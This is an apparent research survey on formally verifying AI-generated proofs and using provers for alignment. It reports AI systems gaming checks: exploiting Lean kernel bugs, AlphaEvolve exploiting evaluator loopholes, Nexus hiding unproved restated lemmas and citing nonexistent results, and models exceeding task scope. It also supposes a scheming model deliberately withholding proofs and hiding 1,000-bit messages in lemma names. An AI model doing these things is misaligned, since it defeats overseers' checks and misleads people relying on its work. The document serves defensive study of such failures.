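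Agreement with a network's outputs is, on its own, a poor test of a circuit hypothesis. A one-line program that returns the largest number in a list would agree with Gross and colleagues' networks 99.92% of the time, but it would not describe the attention head or explain why the networks fail on the remaining lists. ARC's handmade network with 99% accuracy has the same weakness when treated as an explanation. An evaluator for circuit hypotheses must also test the network's internals, through ablation, a proved bound or the error of an estimate.

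Software can already search for circuits by removing connections and keeping only those whose removal changes the score. Far fewer circuits come with guarantees than with scores. On small networks, a verifier could prove that a circuit and the full network agree on every input in some region, using the same bounds and case splits it uses for robustness. For larger models, the crosscoder method might provide guarantees once its bounds are tight enough to be useful.

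The nearest thing to program search in ARC's own field is a contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites people to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Each entry is a program whose error a computer can measure. One entrant in the warm-up round left almost all the research to language models, which started from ARC's published algorithm and repeatedly proposed and tested changes. The write-up lists 69 rejected ideas. This method closely resembles AlphaEvolve's, but the contest is about analysing random networks, while the alignment problem is about trained ones.

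## Whether a passed check means what was intended

Measured error determines which entry wins ARC's contest, and a Lean proof counts once the kernel accepts it. Passing either check doesn't guarantee that people got what they wanted. The checker may have a bug, the formal statement may differ from the claim people care about, or a program may get a high score without doing the task.

### Bugs in the checker

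On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The file contained no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it exploited a bug in the kernel and contained no counterexample. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, which should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so anyone who knew how to exploit the bug could have "proved" any statement, including one about the safety of an AI system.

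In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of the bug. Lean users can define types with parameters, such as "list of numbers", where "numbers" is the parameter. When one type appears inside the definition of another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle it. If a parameter wasn't used to build objects of the inner type, it was dropped from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there could lead the kernel to accept False.

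Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because the front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, checks these expressions itself. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers added the missing check an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

A mathematician is very unlikely to do this by accident, but Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. The strictest check it recommends is comparator, which someone also ran on the natural latents proof. A person first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where harmful code can't reach the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof object. Outside the sandbox, it runs the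 kernel on that object and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. A submission therefore can't pass by changing what a symbol means or tampering with the kernel while it runs.

Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was enough to stop this one because, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July, the bug worked only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug behind the Collatz file got past comparator because the bad definition survived the export and comparator then passed it to the same faulty kernel.

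A second, independently written kernel can catch such errors. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and it checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. However, a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted Kumar's file, because an unrelated bug in that copy let the same expression through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these types was ported from that kernel.

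Lean's release notes (2026) for 21 August list several further soundness fixes, including one for a bug that OpenAI's internal models had found and exploited in two ways. Nanoda caught both exploits but accepted a bogus proof based on another of the bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying its usual check marks beside an absurdly short proof, which exploited a flaw in a function for cutting up text, not in the kernel.

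This record is less alarming than it looks, because fixing a checker's bug once fixes it for all future proofs. Lean's Kernel Arena now runs 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen of the checkers, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, reject all 97. An AI trying to pass off a false theorem would have to get it past several of these at once. The harder problem is that all of them can correctly accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what people intended.

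Verified software can still behave in ways nobody intended. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The attack uncovered two bugs, neither of which contradicted a proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the unverified software on which compiled Lean programs run.

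### The Xena tests

The Xena post from November 2026 proposes four questions for anyone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean":

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it should?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Checking that a Lean proof compiles can take a surprising amount of computing power. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It also had to run in a sandbox, since unknown code can in theory delete files. The proof's axioms need checking too, because Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, and a proof that assumes a false one can compile without errors. One command lists every axiom a theorem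 depends on.

The first question is the only one that requires someone to understand the mathematics. Xena's example is a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

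Authors can also overstate what their code proves. OpenAI's October release came with Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary in the paper. Xena had no reason to think the releases would fail the four tests, but for many of the papers nobody had finished running the tests.

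Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a website that applied the same checks to 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents six tiny files that each seem to prove something absurd, usually that 2 + 2 = 5. Automated checks catch three. The other three change a definition and pass every check, including a second kernel, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice.

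### A theorem about policies that cannot exist

Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, which catches some translation errors, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. But a statement can be true and still be useless. Suppose a team wants to prove that a safe AI never deceives anyone. They define a policy as a rule that picks an action in every situation, and call a policy safe if it always does what the operator requests and never does anything harmful. To cover misuse, they also assume that the operator requests something harmful in at least one situation. No policy can be safe under that assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that safe policies never deceive anyone, but only because there are no safe policies.

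```
def Safe {S A : Type} (request policy : S → A)
    (harmful : A → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, policy s = request s ∧ ¬ harmful (policy s)

theorem safe_never_deceives {S A : Type}
    (request policy : S → A) (harmful deceptive : A → Prop)
    (misuse : ∃ s, harmful (request s))
    (hsafe : Safe request policy harmful) :
    ∀ s, ¬ deceptive (policy s) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := misuse
  obtain ⟨obeys, harmless⟩ := hsafe s
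  rw [obeys] at harmless
  exact absurd hs harmless
```

The proof starts from a situation s in which the request is harmful. A safe policy does what the operator requests, so its action in s is harmful, but a safe policy never does anything harmful. Anything follows from this contradiction. The four lines of proof don't involve deception. If someone deletes the ¬ sign from the conclusion, the same four lines prove that every safe policy deceives in every situation.

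The theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true because no policy meets its assumptions. It uses no suspicious axioms, and a second kernel would accept it. Comparator would too if the team put this statement in the trusted file. If the team's paper gives the same definition in English, the Lean statement also matches the informal one, so the theorem passes all four Xena tests. The mistake is in the team's idea of safety, which they translated correctly into Lean.

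Rute (2025) warned other Lean users that an AI could also plant such a contradiction, for example by placing inconsistent variables just before a theorem, but said such tricks had been rare so far.

The best defence is to ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. A prover can also try to derive False from the assumptions alone, but they may still be contradictory if it fails. Here the team could repair the definition by letting a safe policy do nothing when the request is harmful. An assistant that summarizes a report on request and does nothing when asked to write malware would then meet every assumption, provided doing nothing is harmless. But the theorem would no longer hold, because of a gap that the original proof had hidden. If the operator requests a misleading advertisement and the definition of "harmful" doesn't cover it, a safe policy will write it.

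### Why translation resists full automation

If AI could reliably translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, people might not have to compare the two versions. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how far current systems are from this. For an AI agent with access to Lean, the share of translated statements that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share judged faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of those points were real errors. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in writing code that compiles, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements judged unfaithful. Two other models did much better. Only 4 of their 54 rejected translations turned out to be wrong, and most of the other rejections were mistakes by the AI judges.

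*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In its example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists. But if every choice of n gives a solvable equation, no such smallest number exists, so r is undefined and the remark has no faithful translation.

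The equation x₁ + x₂ = n always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the number described in the book doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore gets n = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts a proof about the number 1, which the book never mentions.

A perfect translator would have to determine, for every equation of this kind, whether n exists. For equations with enough unknowns, checking even a single value of n can be as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. No program can solve the halting problem in general, and here the question covers infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and colleagues show that even a program that could solve the halting problem couldn't answer this question for all such equations, and that other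 ambiguities are harder still.

This limit applies to translators that must handle every possible text. A program could instead use n only after finding a proof that it exists, and otherwise leave the text untranslated. It would sometimes fail to translate a good textbook, but it would never make this particular mistake. People can't resolve every such case either, and they translate mathematics well enough. Bastounis and colleagues leave the design of trustworthy translators to later work and call it a major open problem. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents a system that faithfully translates whole proofs in one restricted field, Euclidean geometry.

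A formal proof can establish a theorem without validating the written argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

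Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company fully formalized its results in Lean. In one lemma, the written paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses five. Elsewhere the two versions prove different bounds by different methods. These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues state that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Lean's official kernel and most of the other checkers in the Kernel Arena accept the formal proof.

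A theorem statement that is mistranslated into formal language affects everyone who relies on the theorem, and asking other AI systems to look for errors may not be enough. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on AI to check the translations. Bastounis and colleagues report that one Lean user examined a book for which Meta claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a single one without a fatal error.

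### Cheating in program search

Program search checks candidates with an evaluator rather than a theorem statement, but an evaluator can also fail to capture what was intended. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in how they had set up a problem instead of solving it. They call this the "cheating phenomenon".

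One cause was evaluators that tested a condition at a limited number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere. For example, suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible average. The right answer is obviously an average of 0. But if the evaluator tests the function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a search could submit

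f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

This function is 0 at all eleven test points and negative everywhere else. Its average is −0.5, a score that no function meeting the intended requirement could get. Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points would catch it, but −sin²(1000πx) would pass that test with the same score.

A better evaluator would limit how steep the function can be. If the slope is never more than L in either direction and neighbouring test points are a distance h apart, the function can fall by at most Lh/2 from its value at the nearest test point. An evaluator that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point therefore accepts only functions that are never negative, though it will also reject some good candidates.

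Georgiev and colleagues name unreliable answers from cheap language models as the other cause. Some of their experiments queried such models, and AlphaEvolve could score higher by exploiting the models' mistakes. This should worry alignment researchers, who often have to use a language model to judge qualities like honesty. Automated alignment researchers that work towards a score have the same incentive to exploit the score's flaws.

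Georgiev and colleagues conclude that evaluators need careful and robust design. For some results they also checked more than the score. They used AlphaEvolve to search for small Kakeya sets in spaces with finitely many points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve's method had to work for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test only some of them. So they asked Deep Think, another Google AI system, for a formula for the size of the sets and a proof, then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they had AlphaProof translate the proof into Lean.

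That worked in three dimensions, where the proofs were long but fairly elementary. In four dimensions, the proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced topic, and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes either, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. Provers have improved a great deal since then and might now be able to handle a similar proof.

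In mathematics, then, cheating usually wastes computing time but doesn't mislead anyone for long, because someone eventually checks the object against the original condition and finds, for example, that a function required to be nonnegative dips below zero. A developer who trains a model to score well on an honesty test may have no such condition to check the model against.

### Is the gap wider in alignment?

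Most definitions in mathematics are old and widely used. Mathematicians know what a prime number is, so they'd quickly notice a library in which 1 counts as prime. Xena describes Mathlib as trustworthy because human experts have checked it carefully. New formalizations have had less scrutiny. Axiom, an AI company, has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

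According to Xena, the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This reasoning is persuasive because the theorem gives a complete list. If the definitions left out a group or described one incorrectly, the theorem would almost certainly be false, and no proof would compile.

A safety theorem usually has the form "if the system meets these conditions, it is safe", and mistakes in the conditions can make it easier to prove. The extreme case is a contradictory definition of a safe policy. The problem is less obvious when real systems rarely meet a condition, or when the definition of "safe" leaves out a kind of harm. An AI rewarded for finding proofs would find these flawed theorems easier to prove, and the proofs would still compile.

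Alignment researchers also have few established results to test a new definition against. If they define trust between agents, they can test the definition on a few clear examples, but there is no long list of accepted theorems that it should reproduce. Mathematicians who define a new kind of number, by comparison, can check whether addition still follows the usual rules.

The gap between a formal statement and what was intended varies across alignment. The natural latents conjecture uses standard quantities from information theory, and someone who had formalized it independently could confirm the statement Lorell had proved. A specification that keeps a program inside its own folder also uses familiar ideas. The gap is wider for terms like "harmful", "honest" and "in control", whose meanings people still dispute.

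The main reply to these worries is that reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised by asking a language model for two translations of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to identify the wrong one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking OpenAI's ten results from August has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. *Why Lean?* (2026) cites an estimate that 95–99% of the proofs in a Lean project need no human review if readers trust Lean's checking and Mathlib.

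People can check what a theorem says without reading its proof, which is a strong reply to the worry that they can't keep up with machine-made proofs. Even in the difficult case of Axiom's theorem, the essential definitions make up only about 2% of the 250,000 lines that the statement's file imports. Several people can share the reading, and each definition needs checking only once. In the safe-policy example, a careful reader could find the contradiction in a few minutes without looking at the proof.

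The reply is weaker when a statement is clear but its definitions are open to dispute. A reader can see which actions a team has classified as harmful and still not know whether the list is complete. People who separately formalize the natural latents conjecture should arrive at equivalent statements, but two teams defining a safe policy probably wouldn't. They would have to settle the difference before a proof could reassure both of them.

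## Whether the work needs a narrow system

It matters whether the prover is a small network that only writes Lean or a general model that can also write malware. Lean's kernel makes it unnecessary to trust whatever found a proof, but it checks only the proof, and a general model can do a great deal else while looking for one.

People use the word "narrow" for three different arrangements:

- a model that can do only one task
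- a general model that someone has given only one task, so the restriction lies in its instructions and permissions
- a general model whose output must pass a formal check before anyone uses it

A model is a narrow system in the strict sense only if it can do nothing else. The other two arrangements often occur together, as in most of Google DeepMind's systems.

| System | What proposes candidates | Can it do other tasks? | What accepts the result |
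|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | a network trained to write Lean proofs | hardly any | Lean |
| FunSearch | a language model | yes, at least other programming | an evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve | general language models | yes | an evaluator |
| AlphaProof Nexus | a general language model, sometimes with AlphaProof's help | yes | Lean |

Even AlphaProof is narrow only at its core, since a general Gemini model translated its training problems and wrote the variants it practises on.

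### AlphaProof Nexus

DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026. The system starts from a Lean file that states a theorem, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof. Markers show which parts of the file it may edit, so it can add lemmas but can't change the theorem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the system.

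In the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a comment on what it learned, and the next session starts from there. A second version lets Gemini send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A third version evolves a shared population of unfinished proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. The full version has both additions.

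Evolutionary search needs graded scores for unfinished proofs, which Lean can't provide. Nexus therefore has a cheaper Gemini model compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A wrong verdict only wastes computing power, because Lean still has to accept the final proof.

Erdős problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof divide the work. Let A be the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large enough N.

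They don't, because some powers of 3 and 4 nearly coincide, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, while any sum that uses a larger member of either set is at least 243, so there are no sums from 207 to 242. The proof repeatedly uses near-coincidences like this one to thin out the sums. In one run, AlphaProof proved every goal Gemini sent it except the main one. Gemini assessed this goal as too big and broke it into smaller lemmas, including one about nearly equal powers and one about the gaps beside them, and AlphaProof proved them all.

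The full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems that people had stated in Lean, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine Erdős results belong to seven numbered problems, and that Nexus unambiguously resolved only four of these. For two others, it settled only some of the parts or a variant.

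The researchers then tried the simpler versions on the nine solved problems, and the basic loop of Gemini and Lean solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the basic loop on two of the hardest problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

This is strong evidence that the general model was the essential component, but the comparison has gaps. The full version had already solved all nine problems, so the test couldn't identify problems that only the basic loop would solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues also describe the run with AlphaProof alone as tree search, which suggests that it left out the test-time reinforcement learning AlphaProof had used on its hardest Olympiad problems. Including that training would have been expensive. As a tool inside Nexus,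 AlphaProof used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, or $60. At the same hourly price, the 500 TPU-days of its largest Olympiad setting would cost around $26,000 per problem.

According to Aarhus University, where the Nexus co-author Gergely Bérczi works, the strongest AI systems for research mathematics are typically agents built around frontier general models, whether they write Lean or ordinary prose.

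### General models on the same conjectures

In August 2026, Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI gave the same 492 OEIS conjectures to general models with a much simpler set-up, described in *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski 2026). Each model had a budget of $50 per conjecture, a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much of the budget was left. It could submit a proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

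| System | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of each one resolved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | about $10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |

On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 to spend on each, the share solved ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. That share rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

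The general models had the advantage of being newer. Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, while GPT-5.5 came out in April and Claude Opus 4.8 at the end of May. Adamczewski's results therefore don't rule out that Nexus's evolutionary search helps, and a fair test would run that search with one of the newer models. He also tried a more elaborate agent that could delegate work to subagents, and separately gave the models 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither change improved the results on the subset.

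People checked that the formal statements behind Nexus's 44 proofs matched the original conjectures, but nobody did this for the 147 statements that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved. Some of those may be mistranslations, which are often easier to settle than the original conjectures, but they seem unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

### Harder problems

Most of the OEIS conjectures are obscure. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia lists no links or references on the sequence. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, selected a much harder set of 68 conjectures for Epoch's next benchmark. Each had to be interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

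Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Further attempts with Astra, some with bigger budgets, brought its total to five at a cost of more than $220,000.

One of those five was a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that there is a fixed positive number c such that the largest member of a set of n numbers is always at least c × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for every positive c, some set has a largest member below that bound.

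According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 remaining problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

The benchmark may understate what models can do, because they have to write everything in Lean. A model might find a correct argument that depends on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, then use up its budget formalizing that theorem. Developers who require formal proofs from a general model will often face the same problem, and so will alignment theorists, whose subject has much less existing Lean code.

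### What happens to the safety argument

A narrow system fits Vanessa Kosoy's argument that proof assistants are a relatively safe way to use AI capability. AlphaProof's network receives proof states and returns tactics, so its developers have little reason to worry that it will plan a cyberattack. If narrow systems could prove as much as general ones, theorists could get the proofs without building a more dangerous model.

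The results of 2026 make that hope look weak for open problems. Someone who insists on a narrow prover currently has to do without many proofs that a general model could find, though the results don't show that a narrow prover is any less safe than Kosoy thought.

It is less clear that a prover needs broad abilities. AlphaProof's network has only 3 billion parameters, and the smaller Gemini models also failed on the nine Erdős problems despite being general. Size and overall strength may matter more than breadth. A company could perhaps build a much larger specialized prover that matches general models, but it has little commercial reason to when it can sell a general model for many other purposes.

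### What a check on the output covers

Epoch's tests are a good example of how to use a general model under a formal check. The model works in a container without network access, and only its Lean source code leaves the container. For the Erdős benchmark, a second container with a clean copy of Lean then runs comparator on the submission. This guards against mistakes and attempts to cheat.

Nexus shows why this is useful. In its failed attempts, it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a helper lemma that restated the theorem, and left that lemma unproved, even when told not to. It also relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. A reader could easily miss either problem in a long prose proof.

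Checking a proof doesn't cover what a model does while it searches for one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model behind the unit-distance disproof took unwanted actions during internal use, and that the company paused access until it had better safeguards. Checking the disproof could not have revealed those actions. In Epoch's tests, the sealed container limits what the model can do. A developer who lets a prover browse the web loses that protection, even if Lean still checks every proof.

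A formal check also can't show whether a model failed on purpose. If developers ask a scheming model to prove that their favourite training method is unsafe, it could find the proof and not submit it. GPT-6 Astra proved one of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts, so ordinary failures are common enough to hide a deliberate one. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the question to several unrelated models, but they would still learn little from the lack of a proof.

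The kernel also does not restrict what other information a proof contains. A model that picks each of 100 lemma names from 1,024 options can encode 1,000 bits, enough for a 125-character message to another AI that reads the file. Developers who need to know only that the theorem is true can check the proof and then delete it, but a theorist who wants to learn from the proof has to keep it.

Giving a general model a small task and few permissions can help with some of this. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divided the formalization of two research papers among four kinds of agent. One drafts the outline and another makes repairs. A third compares the outline's main theorems with the intended statements but can't edit anything. The fourth proves individual lemmas and can change only a small region around each one. Every change must pass an automatic check. The system formalized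 all seven target theorems, while Aristotle, a commercial theorem prover, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Zhang and colleagues designed these limits to stop one agent's mistake from ruining the work of the others. The limits would also make deliberate sabotage harder, but the agents can still do anything their permissions allow.

Developers can also train a general model to stay within its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, as proving many open conjectures is. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model might behave differently in a search that lasts for days. Developers wouldn't need to rely on such a test with a narrow prover, because it lacks the abilities it would need to go beyond its task.

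### The remaining case for specialized provers

Cost used to be a good reason to specialize, and small provers have improved a lot. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) presents an open-source Lean prover with 4 billion parameters. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems, the prover solved 86.1% with up to 32 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialized prover about 167 times its size, solved 82.4%. At the usual precision, a 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes, so it can run on an ordinary gaming computer.

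But general models have also become cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive general model, attempt 1,325 theorems from a benchmark on verifying Rust programs. Claude Opus 5.5 then attempted only those Luna failed to prove. Together they proved every theorem for about $643, or 48 cents each, although the cost of some sessions was not recorded. Opus alone had cost $1,792. A specialized prover could still be cheaper for a company proving millions of verification conditions, but a research group with a few hundred lemmas would save little.

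Open weights are a better reason to use a narrow system. A group that runs a prover on its own computers can keep its questions private, as Kosoy's hypothetical project would want, and can repeat a result even after a company withdraws the model that produced it. Open general models aren't yet a good substitute for the leading closed ones in research mathematics. In an October test by First Proof (2026), a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of ten research problems for about $2,000, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Those proofs were in ordinary language, so the test doesn't show how either model would do in Lean. It also included no specialized provers, though there is little reason to think a small one would have done better.

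Releasing a prover's weights is also less risky than releasing a strong general model's, because a prover is of little use to someone planning an attack. This depends on how limited the prover is. Developers often make a prover by fine-tuning an existing language model, and the prover may keep some of that model's other abilities. A model with 4 billion parameters has few such abilities to keep, but a very large prover might need the same precautions as a general model.

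A small open prover may be most useful in alignment as a second opinion. Before relying on a safety theorem from a general model, a team could have the small prover look for a contradiction in the theorem's assumptions. A model this limited is unlikely to hide a contradiction on purpose, but it could easily miss one. *LAMP* (2026) notes that specialized provers become less effective in unfamiliar domains, and definitions of trust or deception are very different from the competition problems developers usually test these provers on.

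## How much of alignment can be given a checkable objective

A theorem prover or a program search can work on an alignment problem only if it has a checkable objective. There is no good count of the problems that meet this condition, and people disagree about what would count as one problem. But the problems can be sorted into four groups by what a computer could check.

| Kind of problem | Examples | What a computer can check |
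|---|---|---|
| Already stated formally | The computational no-coincidence conjecture; how much proof search two programs need in order to cooperate | A proof or disproof |
| Scoreable by experiment but not provable | Making a model less sycophantic; detecting requests for help with cyberattacks | A score on chosen test cases |
| Formalizable only under assumptions that do most of the work | A guarantee that honest debaters win; working out an agent's beliefs from its choices | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions |
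| No agreed definition | Corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown; whether an AI is trying to help | Nothing yet |

A problem that seems too vague to score can later be given a checkable objective. Researchers made sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, scoreable with tests in which a user states a false belief and the model has to contradict it. ARIA funds a project to formalize eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

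Replacing an informal goal with a checkable objective can change the problem being solved. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, gives the example of a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users. If its developers leave "benefit" undefined and instead measure the time people spend on the platform, content that makes people angry or addicted can score well.

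*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to corrigibility, so researchers are working on problems that lack definitions. But Arb Research, which compiled the review, admits that the review mostly covers work people can already write papers about. Any count based on published work will probably make alignment look more formal than it is.

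### Levine's open problems

The survey comes with the public collection of AI-generated problems that Levine had announced to TsviBT and others on LessWrong. In July 2026, Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of problems overnight. Levine then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the core of the collection.

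The survey includes eight problems in full. On a fairly generous reading, seven have exact statements, and the eighth requires a definition as part of the solution. But only one of the seven is just a claim to prove or refute, and another begins with a special case that is. The remaining five require finding a quantity or a condition, so someone has to propose an answer before a theorem prover can try to prove it. Levine wanted problems that mathematicians could start on without any experience of AI safety, so exact statements are probably more common here than in alignment as a whole.

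Some small networks add perfectly modulo an odd number p with neurons that each use a single frequency. The claim to prove or refute is that, within a region around one of these networks, every perfect solution that is simplest in the sense of singular learning theory must also work this way. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons, so computer algebra might find a counterexample. A proof would connect this kind of simplicity with a mechanism that people can read from the weights.

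Another problem comes from open-source game theory, where Löb's theorem lets two programs cooperate by searching for proofs about each other. A real program has to stop searching at some proof length, so the problem is to find how long the proof that the theorem guarantees may have to be, given a k-symbol proof of the theorem's premise. Designers could use a formula for this length to set the search limit. While checking this problem, Sol found a gap in the published proof of a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch, who had published the bounded theorem, corrected one of its assumptions, and a version of it now has a Lean proof.

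A third problem is more obviously connected to alignment. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to seek the coin, which became clear only when the researchers moved the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, puts the coin in a random place in a fraction ε of training episodes, and asks for the probability that a small network still learns "move right". Nobody knows the answer even for a network of width two. A solution would be a theorem about how training selects a goal, but developers couldn't use it to determine which goal a frontier model has learned.

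Some theorems that already exist depend heavily on their assumptions. Levine describes one by Richens and Everitt that recovers an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment B cures 30% of all patients, while treatment A works only in patients with a certain gene. An observer wants to know how effective the agent believes A is in those patients, so they vary the share of patients with the gene and see when the agent switches from B to A. If it switches at 50%, the two treatments must look equally good to it at that point:

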